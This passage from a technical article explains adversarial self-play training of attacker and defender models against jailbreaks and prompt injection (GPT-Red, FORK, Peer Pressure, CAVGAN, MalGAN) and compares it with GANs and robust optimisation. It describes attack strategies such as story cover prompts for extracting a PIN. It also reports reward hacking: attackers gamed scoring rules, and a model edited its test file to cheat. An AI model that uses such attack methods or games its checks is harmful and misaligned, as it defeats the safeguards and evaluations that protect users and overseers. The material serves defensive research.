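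The contest involved only single prompts, and its benefits carried over poorly to longer conversations. An attack method that plans over several turns still succeeded 66% of the time against the 14-billion-parameter model, down from 76%, and 80% of the time against the 7-billion-parameter model, down from 88%. By contrast, the success rate of a method that refines a single prompt fell by about half against the larger model, from 21.8% to 10.8%.

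### GPT-Red's self-play loop

Developers can also use self-play to avoid depending on a fixed collection. *GPT-Red* describes the largest published training run of this kind, which used about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI's researchers argue that attacks from human testers, prompted models and real incidents are too few. A model rewarded for resisting them soon overfits to their patterns and remains vulnerable to attackers who adapt. As models gain new tools and uses, a collection also covers a smaller share of the ways to attack them.

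GPT-Red didn't start from a jailbreak corpus. OpenAI began with GPT-5.5, a general model, which according to MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* had no training as a hacker. Most of the training concerned prompt injection, with less on jailbreaks. Each game follows these steps:

1. The system chooses a task, such as answering a question from search results, and a defender to carry it out.
2. It gives the attacker a goal, such as obtaining simulated private data, and one place in the material where it may write.
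3. The attacker tests drafts on the defender and submits a final version.
4. Automatic checks decide whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The defender reads the attack and continues its task. The attacker earns a reward for reaching its goal, and the defender for resisting the attack and completing the task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Without the validity checks, the attacker could win by changing something no outsider controls, such as the search tool itself. For jailbreaks, the checks also reject prompts that don't resemble a plausible conversation and prompts that already contain the forbidden information and only ask the model to rework it. Label checks serve a similar purpose in contests with a detector, where Apple's generator had earned rewards by writing prompts that didn't match their labels.

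The researchers inspected examples and judged these checks highly effective, but they didn't report an error rate. Some of their attackers still learnt to exploit ambiguities in the defender's instructions or in the scoring rules. OpenAI now uses attacks of this kind as one of its tests.

### One opponent or many?

An attacker that trains against one unchanging defender tends to repeat itself. In the Self-RedTeam experiments, such an attacker used a single tactic for 86.3% of its attacks, as classified by GPT-4o using WildTeaming's list of 35 tactics. With self-play, no tactic exceeded 30% of attacks. The repetitive attacker also kept the original intent of the requests it was supposed to rewrite only about 60% of the time.

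But a defender that learns isn't always enough to keep attacks varied. Without the private reasoning, self-play produced the least varied attacks of all. Tava had also found that an attacker's variety fell almost as far against a learning target as against a fixed one.

OpenAI saw the same problem in early experiments with a single defender, where the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. To fix this, it trained the attacker against many defenders at once, including some that were especially good at resisting different kinds of attack, so the attacker had to look for weaknesses specific to each one. In one experiment with nine frozen defenders, attacks that had worked on one defender often failed on the other eight, which suggests that the attacker had learnt more than one kind of attack.

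Another way to get many opponents is to keep old versions. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) trained a guardrail that checks an AI agent's actions before they take effect. When the guardrail rejects an action, it gives a reason that the attacker can read. The attacker and the guardrail are both language models with fixed weights. Each keeps a written list of lessons, which another model revises after each round.

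The researchers saved every version and put the results in a cross-play matrix $M$, where $M_{ij}$ is the share of harmful goals that attacker $i$ achieves against guardrail $j$. They then chose opponents for the next round by solving

$$\max_x\min_y\ x^\top M y,$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the probabilities of picking each attacker and each guardrail. This favours the versions that are hardest to beat. With the two specialised defenders in the X/Y example, the solution picks each attacker and each defender half the time, and attacks succeed 45% of the time. If the combined defender joins them, the solution always picks it, and the rate falls to 25%. Man and colleagues also gave every old version a small chance of being picked.

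They then tested the guardrail on tasks from outside its training. The agent and the guardrail used the same language models as in training, but a different model played the attacker. They also tested versions with one part of the method removed:

| Guardrail | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 31.1% | 68.4% |
| Trained against the latest opponent only | 36.2% | 67.5% |
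| Trained against an attacker that never learnt | 35.8% | 64.2% |
| No lessons, with explanations | 39.3% | 60.1% |
| No lessons, with one fixed rejection message | 30.3% | 58.6% |

Training against a learning attacker reduced attack success only when the researchers also kept the attacker's older versions. Without those versions, it worked about as well as training against an attacker that never learnt. Each result comes from a single training run, so a difference of five points could be due to chance. The last row shows that a guardrail with no lessons could be just as secure if it explained nothing. The contest mainly helped the agent complete more legitimate tasks.

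The choice of guardrail model mattered more than the choice of opponents. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the same list of lessons, attack success fell from 31.1% to 22.1%, and the agent completed 86.1% of legitimate tasks.

Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Pressure*, instead trained four attackers and four defenders together, keeping one side fixed while the other learnt. Each attacker and defender was a small set of trained weights added to a shared language model. Every 50 rounds, the researchers replaced the weakest member of each side with an altered copy of a stronger one or a blend of two.

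They scored each member against others on its own side that had faced exactly the same situation:

$$A_i=R_i-\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{k\neq i}R_k,$$

where $R_i$ is the member's reward and $m$ is the number of members compared. For example, if two attackers try the same request against the same defenders and earn 0.3 and 0.1, the first is credited with 0.2 and the second with −0.2. An attacker therefore gets no credit for having been given an easy request.

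Most of their work concerns hidden weaknesses in computer code, but they also applied the method to jailbreaks. The attackers rewrote harmful prompts, and the defenders acted as guards for a separate target model. One classifier judged success in training, and two others judged it in the final test on 1,725 prompts:

| Guard | Attack success, judged by WildGuard | Attack success, judged by Llama Guard 3 | Safe prompts refused |
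|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 37.1% | 2.1% |
| Trained on fixed data | 9.2% | 9.9% | 3.5% |
| One attacker and one defender | 8.2% | 8.9% | 3.7% |
| Four of each, with ordinary scoring | 5.9% | 6.5% | 3.9% |
| Four of each, with matched scoring | 4.6% | 5.3% | 3.8% |

Training a single attacker against a single defender lowered attack success by only one point more than training on fixed data. Using populations lowered it by more than two further points, and matched scoring by another 1.3. Both test judges ranked the guards in the same order, so the guards had probably not just learnt to exploit the training judge. On the 250 safe prompts used to measure refusals, the trained guards differed by at most one refusal. However, the test used fixed attacks, and a new attacker trained against the final guard might do better.

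### Does the improvement continue?

A defender's training score can keep rising after the contest has stopped being useful. If the attacker gets stuck on one attack, the defender might cut that attack's success rate from 10% to 5% and then to 2%, while another attack still succeeds 80% of the time. Pahwa and colleagues describe this problem, and so they measured progress against fixed opponents.

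In their main experiment on code, the attackers' chance of getting a weakness past the original defenders rose from 19% to 37%, and the defenders' accuracy against the original attackers rose from 62% to 89%. But when current attackers faced current defenders, the attackers' success rate averaged 14% with no clear trend. Without the tests against original opponents, the researchers could have mistaken that flat result for a stalled contest.

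They found similar progress with jailbreaks. The attackers' success rate against WildGuard, used here as an outside guard, rose from 12.4% to 27.8%. The guard from their contest let through only 9.3% of the same prompts.

In a smaller experiment before the main GPT-Red run, the attacker's success rate repeatedly rose when it found a new approach and fell when the defender learnt to resist it. In cross-play, later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones against every saved defender, old or new, which suggests real progress rather than the X/Y cycle. If the attacker had been alternating between two approaches, each new version would have done better against some defenders and worse against others. The defenders also improved fairly steadily on separate tests, and faster than defenders trained against attackers that didn't learn.

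In the FORK contest, the guardrail improved mostly in the early updates. The average attack success rate across all the saved attackers fell from 51.0% against the original guardrail to 36.5% after its first update and 32.7% after its second. It then stayed between about 33% and 38%. The researchers chose the guardrail from the second update for use, so the last two updates brought no benefit.

The attackers kept making small gains. Each update after the first raised their success rate against the guardrail they faced, from 35.9% to 37.5%, from 31.2% to 35.9%, and from 37.5% to 39.1%. The contest used only 65 pairs of harmful and legitimate tasks, and each pair accounts for about 1.5 percentage points, so these gains amount to one, three and one extra successes.

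No version of the attacker was best against every guardrail. The third did best against the three earliest guardrails, the second against the next, and the fourth against the last. The guardrail may have been forgetting some defences as it learnt others, or the differences could be due to chance. The results also come from the tasks used in training, so they describe this contest but can't be used to predict success rates elsewhere.

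### How well did GPT-5.6 resist new attacks?

OpenAI added GPT-Red's attacks to the training of GPT-5.6. It had used attacks from less capable versions of GPT-Red to train each main model since GPT-5.2. To test whether GPT-5.6 could resist attacks it hadn't been trained on, the researchers trained it on the weaker half of a set of attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also excluded from training one dataset from each area of use, such as web search, and all tasks involving coding agents. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in every held-out group, and 89% in the group where it did best.

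Other tests gave higher scores:

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red making new attacks in scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' competition | Fewer than 4% succeeded | Higher for each earlier model tested, back to GPT-5.3 |
| Recorded human attacks from that competition | None succeeded, after correction of one grading error | – |
| A class of chat attack in which one trained attacker had specialised | 95.9% resisted | 5.2% resisted by GPT-5.1 |

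OpenAI also told MIT Technology Review that more than 90% of a selection of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked against GPT-5, and fewer than 23% against GPT-5.6. The 23% is not directly comparable with the 4%, which is an average over new attempts.

The recorded human attacks are useful evidence because they are independent of GPT-Red, but they can't adapt to a new model. GPT-Red could adapt by testing drafts on GPT-5.6, but it had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, which may partly explain its lower success against GPT-5.6. When Paulus and colleagues trained their generator further against hardened targets, it regained about a third of its original success rate. A comparable test would be to train a new version of GPT-Red against GPT-5.6.

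Real attackers might also do worse than GPT-Red did, because OpenAI ran the test without the additional safeguards its products have. OpenAI measured all of these scores itself, mainly on prompt injection. GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, images and multi-turn conversations, and MIT Technology Review reports that it is still weak at the last two.

OpenAI still uses human testers for this reason. When the testers find a new attack, the company can use GPT-Red to look for variations on it, much as Peng and colleagues generated variants from a single example. Jessica Ji, a security analyst at Georgetown University, told the magazine that the results look promising and that it would help to know where human testing is most needed.

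### How to read a cross-play matrix

Suppose the attacker in the X/Y example starts with X and switches after each update to the defender. The cross-play matrix would look like this:

| | Defender 1, trained on X | Defender 2, trained on Y | Defender 3, trained on X | Defender 4, trained on Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1, using X | 10% | 80% | 10% | 80% |
| Attacker 2, using Y | 80% | 10% | 80% | 10% |
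| Attacker 3, using X | 10% | 80% | 10% | 80% |
| Attacker 4, using Y | 80% | 10% | 80% | 10% |

Testing each defender only against the attacks it had just trained on gives the diagonal, where attack success is always 10%. Testing it after the attacker's next move always gives 80%. The cycle is visible in the alternating pattern and in the averages, which are 45% for every row and column, but not in either result alone.

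If both sides were improving, the percentages would instead rise down each column and fall along each row, as in the invented example that introduced O'Neill and colleagues' fooling matrix.

Different outcomes can look alike when current opponents face each other, so it helps to compare several tests:

| Attack success when | Both sides improve | The contest cycles | The attacker is stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
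| Newer attackers face an old defender | Rises | Rises and falls | Stays level |
| An old attacker faces newer defenders | Falls | Rises and falls | Falls if it uses the same attacks |
| Current opponents face each other | Can rise, fall or stay level | Depends on who moved last | Falls |
| Independent attackers face newer defenders | Falls | Shows no lasting fall | Falls little, if at all |

The matrix should come with a second one for harmless prompts, because a defender that refuses more of everything will also produce falling percentages along every row. Man and colleagues checked for this by measuring the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed when there was no attacker. It stayed between 81.5% and 85.6% for all their guardrails, so blanket refusal didn't cause the early fall in attack success.

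Small differences between cells could often be due to chance. If 36% of attacks succeed in a sample of 65 tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 12 points in either direction. Comparing two versions on the same tasks reduces the uncertainty, but only repeating the whole training run can show whether another contest would produce the same pattern. Errors in the judge's verdicts can also affect every cell. Comparing a sample of its verdicts with those of humans, or of a judge not used in training, can reveal such errors.

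Even a matrix that shows steady progress covers only the saved attackers. If none of them used a third family of attacks, Z, the final defender could stop nearly all X and Y attacks and still let through every Z attack. Developers can look for such gaps by freezing the final defender, training several new attackers against it from different starting points, and having human testers attack it too.

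## Is this a generative adversarial network?

Training an attack generator and a detector in turn looks much like training a generative adversarial network (GAN), and both O'Neill and colleagues and Ilin and colleagues refer to GANs. But the two training processes should end differently, because an attack generator has a different goal from a GAN's generator, which only has to imitate real data.

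### The best discriminator

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compared the generator to counterfeiters and the other model, the discriminator, to the police. The generator $G$ turns random numbers $z$ into a sample, such as an image of a handwritten digit. The discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that a sample $x$ came from the real data and not from the generator. The two models train on the objective

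$$\min_G\max_D\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))].$$

The first term is high when the discriminator gives real samples high scores, and the second is high when it gives generated samples low scores. Training the discriminator raises the sum, and training the generator lowers it.

To find the best discriminator, suppose the generator stays fixed and produces each sample $x$ with probability $p_g(x)$. That sample then contributes

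$$p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x)+p_g(x)\log(1-D(x))$$

to the objective. If the discriminator can give every sample its own score, we can maximise each contribution separately. Its slope is zero when

$$\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{D(x)}=\frac{p_g(x)}{1-D(x)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad D^*(x)=\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)}.$$

For example, a sample that is three times as common in the real data as in the generator's output should get a score of 0.75.

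If the generator imitates the data perfectly, $p_g(x)$ equals $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ for every sample, and the discriminator can do no better than score every sample 1/2. The objective is then $\log\frac12+\log\frac12$, or about −1.39. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this is the lowest value the generator can reach against the best discriminator, and that only perfect imitation reaches it. For any other generator, the value is higher by twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart $p_g$ and $p_{\text{data}}$ are.

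The score of 1/2 applies only to samples that can occur. *A Mathematical Introduction to Generative Adversarial Nets (GAN)* (2020) states that the result holds almost everywhere under the data distribution. Any score is equally good for a sample that neither the data nor the generator ever produces. The score of 1/2 also assumes that the discriminator trains on equal numbers of real and generated samples.

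### What plays the part of the real data?

If the PIN assistant's developer uses a jailbreak corpus as the real data, the discriminator learns to tell collected cover stories from generated ones. It never trains on harmless prompts, so its training doesn't determine how it scores a user's question about opening hours. It also gives a human-written cover story a high score for being real, but that score doesn't measure whether the operator should block the prompt.

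The generator in this version learns to imitate the prompts in the corpus, including those that failed as attacks. Likelihood training on the corpus has the same goal and doesn't need a discriminator.

The developer could instead use harmless traffic as the real data. The discriminator then learns the distinction that matters to the operator, but the generator can satisfy the ordinary GAN objective by writing harmless prompts, such as questions about opening hours. No detector can distinguish a perfect imitation of a harmless prompt from a real one, but the imitation is useless as an attack.

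The generator therefore has to make its prompts look harmless while keeping them harmful:

$$\min_{p_a\in\mathcal{H}}\max_D\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{harmless}}}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_a}[\log(1-D(x))],$$

where $p_a$ is the distribution of attacks and $\mathcal{H}$ contains only distributions of prompts that are really harmful. A GAN has no such constraint. Something has to decide which prompts satisfy it, and that is the judge's role. Ilin and colleagues' generator got high rewards by breaking this rule, since it wrote safe prompts when asked for unsafe ones.

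The detectors in the earlier contests learnt to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, whether a person or a generator had written them. Ilin and colleagues' generator produced both kinds. Unlike a GAN's discriminator, the detector therefore never had to predict whether a prompt was generated.

### Can a discriminator replace the judge?

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combined a GAN-style discriminator with an independent check, using harmless tasks. In one experiment, a language model learned to fix bugs in programs. Automatic tests checked whether each fix worked, while a discriminator compared it with fixes that people had written. The reward was

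$$r=\mathbf{1}[\text{the fix passes the tests}]\cdot D,$$

where $D$ is the discriminator's probability that a person wrote the fix. A fix that looks human but doesn't work earns nothing.

With this reward, the share of bugs the model fixed rose from 50% to 65%, and its edits stayed about as small as people's. Training on the tests alone also improved accuracy, but the model learned to rewrite programs from scratch. Training on the discriminator alone kept the edits small but did not improve accuracy. The discriminator did not become a substitute for the tests because small edits are much easier to recognise from examples than correct ones. A detector's score is similarly poor evidence that an attack is still harmful.

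In another experiment, the discriminator did make up for a faulty check. The model could cheat at arithmetic puzzles by editing the file that tested its answers. When Damani and colleagues fine-tuned the model on example solutions and then rewarded it for passing the tests, it cheated more than 96% of the time, even with penalties for drifting from the fine-tuned model. With the discriminator, it cheated 1% of the time, even though 10% of the example solutions cheated. The researchers suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator classified it as typical of the model and gave it a lower reward.

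A detector trained on harmless traffic would have the opposite effect on an attack generator. The generator's easiest way to cheat is to write a harmless prompt that the judge mistakes for an attack. Such a prompt resembles the harmless traffic, so the detector's score increases the reward for cheating. The arithmetic example therefore doesn't show that an attack contest could work with an unreliable judge.

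### An attacker that can imitate only part of the traffic

Suppose a detector can distinguish only three types of prompt to the PIN assistant:

- Type A prompts demand the number directly.
- Type B prompts ask for a story in which someone reads a number aloud.
- Type C prompts are routine questions, such as one about opening hours.

Harmless traffic is 20% type B and 80% type C. An attack can be type A or B, but not type C, because a routine question doesn't extract the PIN.

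If a share $\pi$ of all prompts are attacks, the best score for a prompt $x$ is the probability that it is an attack:

$$s^*(x)=\frac{\pi\,p_a(x)}{\pi\,p_a(x)+(1-\pi)\,p_{\text{harmless}}(x)}.$$

No harmless user sends a type A prompt, so the detector can block all such prompts without false alarms. The attacker therefore moves entirely to type B. In an ordinary GAN, the generator would keep changing until it also wrote type C prompts 80% of the time, but here it has to stop before that point.

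When half of all prompts are attacks, 100 prompts include 50 type B attacks and 10 harmless type B prompts. The best score for type B is 50/60, or 0.83. When 1% are attacks, 10,000 prompts include 100 type B attacks and 1,980 harmless type B prompts, and the best score is 100/2,080, or 0.05.

| Type of prompt | Share of harmless traffic | Share of attacks after the move | Best score, half are attacks | Best score, 1% are attacks | Score in a GAN after perfect imitation |
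|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, direct demands | 0% | 0% | 1 if any appear | 1 if any appear | Never appears |
| B, stories | 20% | 100% | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| C, routine questions | 80% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The value of the GAN objective shows how far the attacker gets. With equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, the value is 0 if the detector can separate them perfectly and −1.39 if it can't separate them at all. Here it is

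$$\log\tfrac56+0.2\log\tfrac16\approx-0.54,$$

so the attacker gains from imitating the stories but remains far from perfect imitation.

A score of 0.83 is not necessarily a success for the detector, because blocking type B also blocks 20% of the harmless traffic. When 1% of prompts are attacks, the operator blocks almost 20 harmless prompts for every attack. By the threshold rule for detectors, blocking type B is worthwhile only if a missed attack is at least about 20 times as bad as a false alarm. The share of harmless traffic blocked also depends on the assistant's users. If only 2% of harmless prompts were stories, as might be true for a bank's assistant, the score for type B would be 0.34 and blocking it would block 2% of the harmless traffic.

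Further training can't improve these scores, because they are already the best possible for a detector that sees only the three types. If the detector also reads the reply, it can check whether the story contains the real PIN and avoid flagging stories that don't. Anthropic made a similar change when it replaced separate classifiers for prompts and replies with one that reads both together.

### Why text GANs needed rewards

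A GAN's generator normally learns from the discriminator's gradient, which shows how a small change to each part of the output would change the score. This works for images because a pixel can become slightly brighter, but a word can't change slightly in the same way. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (Goodfellow, 2017) lists discrete outputs such as words as an open problem for GANs and suggests reinforcement learning as one solution.

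In *SeqGAN*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) trained a text generator against a discriminator. The generator chose one word at a time, and its reward was the discriminator's score for the finished text. To judge an unfinished text, they had the generator complete it several times and averaged the scores. Many researchers then built variations on SeqGAN, but they usually measured the quality of the text and not its variety.

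Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, found that ordinary likelihood training worked better. They compared models at different temperatures, a setting that controls how much randomness a model uses when choosing words. One test used artificial text from a known source, so the researchers could calculate how probable each model's output was. Lower scores are better:

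| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| Best of four text GANs | 6.91 |
| Likelihood training, normal temperature | 9.40 |
| Likelihood training, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |

Reducing the randomness was enough to outperform all four GANs. This test ignores variety, so a model could do well by repeating one very probable sentence. But when Caccia and colleagues measured quality and variety together, the likelihood-trained models still did better than the GANs. They had tried six times as many combinations of settings for their own GAN as for the likelihood-trained model. They also found that most of the published text-GAN programs were prone to extreme mode collapse.

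*Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) reports a much smaller gap between GANs and likelihood training. Researchers have since returned to GAN-style methods for large language models. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), a student model learns to imitate a teacher's replies, which serve as the real data. The discriminator's score is again used as a reward. The researchers found that the student and the discriminator both needed preliminary training before adversarial training began. *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a complete GAN-style game for fine-tuning, following earlier attempts with small models.

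The lack of a gradient is mainly a practical difference between an attack generator and an image GAN. Goodfellow described even the ordinary GAN as a strange kind of reinforcement learning, in which the generator receives the gradient of its reward and the reward changes as the discriminator learns. An attack generator usually doesn't receive that gradient, but its reward also changes as the detector learns.

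This moving reward also limits what we can learn from a detector's score. *GLARE* (2026) uses a discriminator's score to train a model that forecasts social behaviour, and cautions against treating the score as a calibrated measure of quality independent of the current generator. The formula for $D^*$ contains $p_g$, so the score depends on what the generator currently produces. In the PIN example, a detector trained only while attackers sent direct demands would give type B a score of 0, which would be correct for those attacks but no longer useful once the attacker changed tactics.

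### Which model does the developer keep?

The developer of an image GAN wants a generator that produces realistic images. If training succeeds completely, the discriminator can no longer tell real images from generated ones, and the developer can discard it. A defender wants to keep the detector, so for them the same result would be a complete failure.

Goodfellow contrasts GANs with noise-contrastive estimation, an older method with the same objective formula. In that method, the generator is a fixed source of noise, and the useful model is part of the discriminator. A developer who trains a jailbreak detector against an attack generator also keeps the discriminator, which is the detector, but the attacks change during training.

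*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) describes a closer match from outside security. A generator takes a correct step in a chain of reasoning and tries to introduce an error that a classifier will miss. The classifier is the model the researchers want. The rewards also depend on whether the step is actually correct, so the generator shouldn't be rewarded for leaving the step correct and calling it wrong. This condition serves the same purpose as the judge in a jailbreak contest.

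The target model adds another difference, because an attack has to get past the detector and then work on the target. Suppose an imperfect detector lets through 10% of direct demands for the PIN and 90% of stories. If the assistant reveals the PIN for 60% of the demands that reach it but only 5% of the stories, direct demands succeed 6% of the time and stories 4.5%. The attacker should prefer direct demands, even though the detector catches most of them. If the developer then trains the assistant to refuse direct demands, stories become the better attack even though the detector hasn't changed.

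A generator trained only to fool the detector would choose the stories in both cases. So a low rate of fooling the detector doesn't by itself show how often attacks succeed, and an attack that always fools the detector may be harmless if the target refuses it.

### What carries over from GANs?

The alternating updates are the clearest similarity. Goodfellow and colleagues repeatedly updated the discriminator one or more times, then the generator once. Training the discriminator fully before each generator update would have taken too much computation and made the discriminator overfit to a limited dataset. But they warned against training the generator for too long without updating the discriminator, because the generator could turn many different random inputs into the same output.

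Alternating updates don't guarantee progress. Goodfellow's tutorial illustrates this with a game in which one player controls $x$ and tries to lower the product $xy$, while the other controls $y$ and tries to raise the product. The equilibrium is $x=y=0$. If both players continuously follow their own gradients, they circle the equilibrium without getting closer to it.

If they instead take simultaneous steps of size $\eta$, each step multiplies their distance from the equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$. With $\eta=0.1$, the distance grows by 64% over 100 steps. Small alternating steps prevent this growth, but the players still circle. The X/Y attacks on the PIN assistant had the same problem.

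An attack generator can also stall, as a GAN's generator can, when its opponent is too strong. Early in GAN training, the discriminator may give a generated sample only a 1% chance of being real. Under the original objective, the generator's learning signal is proportional to that 1%. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that the generator maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which makes the signal proportional to the other 99%. This fix doesn't work for an attack generator that receives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If every attempt fails, its developer needs a more detailed score or an easier opponent.

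Mode collapse occurs in both kinds of contest too. Against a fixed discriminator, a GAN's generator does best by producing only the highest-scoring sample. When the discriminator learns to reject that sample, the generator can move to another. Goodfellow's tutorial shows a generator cycling through a dataset in this way. Trainers can let the discriminator compare a batch of generated samples with a batch of real ones, so it can recognise repetition.

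But a GAN's collapse is always a failure, because real data is varied and the generator is supposed to match it. In the PIN example, the attacker's best strategy is to send only type B prompts, so a generator that narrows to those prompts has found the solution to the game. A developer who wants varied training data has to encourage variety separately.

Tava's attacker also lost variety against a target that never changed. Reward training can cause this collapse even when the target isn't learning, so collapse isn't evidence that a system behaves like a GAN.

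### MalGAN and the rule that keeps malware working

The idea of using a GAN to write attacks is older than jailbreaks. *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* (Hu and Tan, 2017) applied it to malware. The paper represented each program as a list of ones and zeros showing which of 160 system functions the program used. Its generator, MalGAN, could add functions to the list but not remove any, because removing one might stop the malware from working.

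This rule serves the same purpose as a judge for jailbreaks. The generator can't get past the detector by turning the malware into a harmless program, since everything the malware needs stays in place. But the generator changes only the list of functions, not the program itself, so the method assumes that someone could add the extra functions without breaking anything.

MalGAN's discriminator also differs from a normal one. The attacker can't see inside the detector, so the discriminator learns to copy the detector's verdicts and supplies the gradient that trains the generator. The detector never changes, and no model judges how well generated data imitates real data. Hu and Tan also worked with ones and zeros, which block gradients as words do, so they had to use numbers between 0 and 1 during training.

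Hu and Tan tested six types of detector, which caught between 92% and 96% of the original malware in the test set. The detectors caught at most 0.2% of the altered examples, or at most 2.1% when the detectors and MalGAN had trained on different data. The detection rate fell unevenly during training, which Hu and Tan attribute to the usual instability of GANs. The detectors stayed fixed in these tests, so the results don't show what happens after a defender responds.

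More recent work on malware focuses more on the limits of what an attacker can change. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) points out that attackers can add useless material to a program's file to alter almost any feature a detector reads from it, and argues that developers should address this when they choose the features, before training a classifier. For example, if an attacker can only add functions, a detector whose score never falls when a program gains a function will resist every MalGAN-style attack.

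A jailbreak detector can't use the same rule. Attackers can remove or replace words as well as add them, and adding words can make a harmful request harmless. For example, "What is the PIN?" is an attack on the assistant, but adding an instruction to translate the question into French makes it harmless. No simple rule determines which changes preserve the harm, so the judge has to assess each prompt.

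### CAVGAN, a GAN on internal activations

*CAVGAN* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of discrete words by working with a language model's activations, which are numbers that can change slightly. The discriminator's gradient can therefore pass to the generator. The generator alters the activations of a harmful prompt to make them look harmless. The discriminator learns to separate the activations of harmless prompts from both the altered and unaltered activations of harmful ones.

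For defence, Li and colleagues used the discriminator as a probe. If it flags a user's prompt, the language model answers again with a safety warning added to the prompt. They tested this on a public set of jailbreak prompts and on ordinary harmless instructions:

| Target model | Attacks resisted without defence | Attacks resisted with CAVGAN | Instructions answered without defence | Instructions answered with CAVGAN |
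|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.1% | 91.1% | 98.0% | 91.4% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 11.3% | 77.2% | 99.6% | 93.6% |
| Mistral-8B | 18.6% | 76.4% | 99.6% | 91.1% |

CAVGAN resisted an average of 81.6% of attacks across the three models. The 84.2% in the abstract is the average for Qwen and Llama alone. The better of two rival defences, which checks random variations of each prompt, resisted between 71.2% and 78.6% of the attacks and answered between 85.8% and 92.8% of the instructions. CAVGAN did better on both measures for all three models.

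It still reduced the share of ordinary instructions answered by 6 to 9 percentage points, which would be a large drop for a public assistant. The discriminator may also have flagged more harmless prompts than these figures suggest, because the model could still answer a flagged prompt on its second attempt. The test didn't use harmless prompts that resemble attacks, so the reduction could be larger for some users.

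The discriminator trained on only 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, which makes these results impressive. But the main experiments don't include a discriminator trained on the same prompts without the generator. Earlier researchers had found that a simple classifier can often separate harmful from harmless prompts by their activations, a finding CAVGAN relies on, so such a classifier might have done as well as the discriminator.

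The attacks in training were also unlike those that most users can make. The generator changes the model's activations directly, and there may be no prompt that would produce the same activations. Training on these changes could still help against written jailbreaks if both move the activations in a similar direction. The test on written jailbreaks is consistent with this, but without the missing comparison it can't show that the generator contributed.

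Even this system doesn't have a GAN's endpoint. With three groups of examples in its objective, the best discriminator is

$$D^*(h)=\frac{p_{\text{harmless}}(h)}{p_{\text{harmless}}(h)+p_{\text{harmful}}(h)+p_{\text{altered}}(h)},$$

where $h$ is a set of activations. Suppose the generator made altered prompts match harmless ones perfectly. Both groups would get a score of 1/2, while unaltered harmful prompts with distinct activations would still get 0. The discriminator would remain useful against plain harmful requests but couldn't recognise the generator's attacks. Its value as a jailbreak detector depends on the generator not succeeding completely.

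### Which description predicts more?

Robust optimisation is a rival description that starts with the changes an attacker may make. *REPLICANT* (2026), a study of malware detectors, presents adversarial training in this form. In symbols, the detector's parameters $\theta$ should solve

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\max_{x'\in\Delta(x_i)}\ell\big(s_\theta(x'),y_i\big),$$

where $\Delta(x_i)$ is the set of permitted changes to example $x_i$, $y_i$ is its label, and $\ell$ is the detector's loss. For malware, the permitted changes are those that keep the program working. For jailbreaks, they would be rewordings that keep the request harmful. Harmless users don't disguise their prompts, so for them the set would contain only the original prompt.

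In self-play, the same opponents are players who learn from each other over time, and the focus is on the order of their moves and which past opponents they face. In active learning, the detector improves by getting labels for the examples most likely to correct it, and the attack generator finds useful examples for a person or model to label. O'Neill and colleagues' experiment, which used a human labeller, fits this second description well.

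These descriptions lead to different predictions:

| Description | Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| GAN | Generated prompts become indistinguishable from real data, and the detector falls to chance | O'Neill and colleagues' later detectors were harder to fool |
| Robust optimisation | Protection covers the permitted attacks and may not extend further | Defences trained on generated attacks were often weaker against hand-written ones |
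| Self-play | Opponents may cycle or forget unless they keep facing old ones | Man and colleagues' guardrail did worse when trained only against the latest attacker, though in a single run |
| Active learning | Early corrections help most, and the result depends on the labels | Most of O'Neill and colleagues' gain after initial fine-tuning came in the first round |

Robust optimisation predicts the most about a finished detector. It explains the gap between familiar and unfamiliar attacks, as well as what went wrong in Ilin and colleagues' contest. Their generator could go beyond the permitted changes by writing a prompt that no longer matched its label, so a higher loss didn't necessarily mean a better attack. The GAN comparison doesn't reveal this problem, because a GAN's labels show only where a sample came from and are always correct.

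Robust optimisation requires finding the worst rewording that keeps a request harmful, but nobody can list or search them all. Any search finds only some of the successful attacks, so the detector's true worst case may be much worse than the measured one. The formula also doesn't describe how training reaches the solution. Self-play is more useful for that because it predicts the cycles and suggests the remedies.

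In the PIN example, robust optimisation gives the result without any rounds of training. Once we know that attacks can be type A or B and that harmless users send only B and C, we can work out that the attacker will use B and that blocking it will also block 20% of harmless traffic. Self-play would reach this result only after the attacker had tried B, and active learning only after someone had labelled an example of it. But if the list of possible attacks had left out type B, robust optimisation would have led us to predict a perfect detector.
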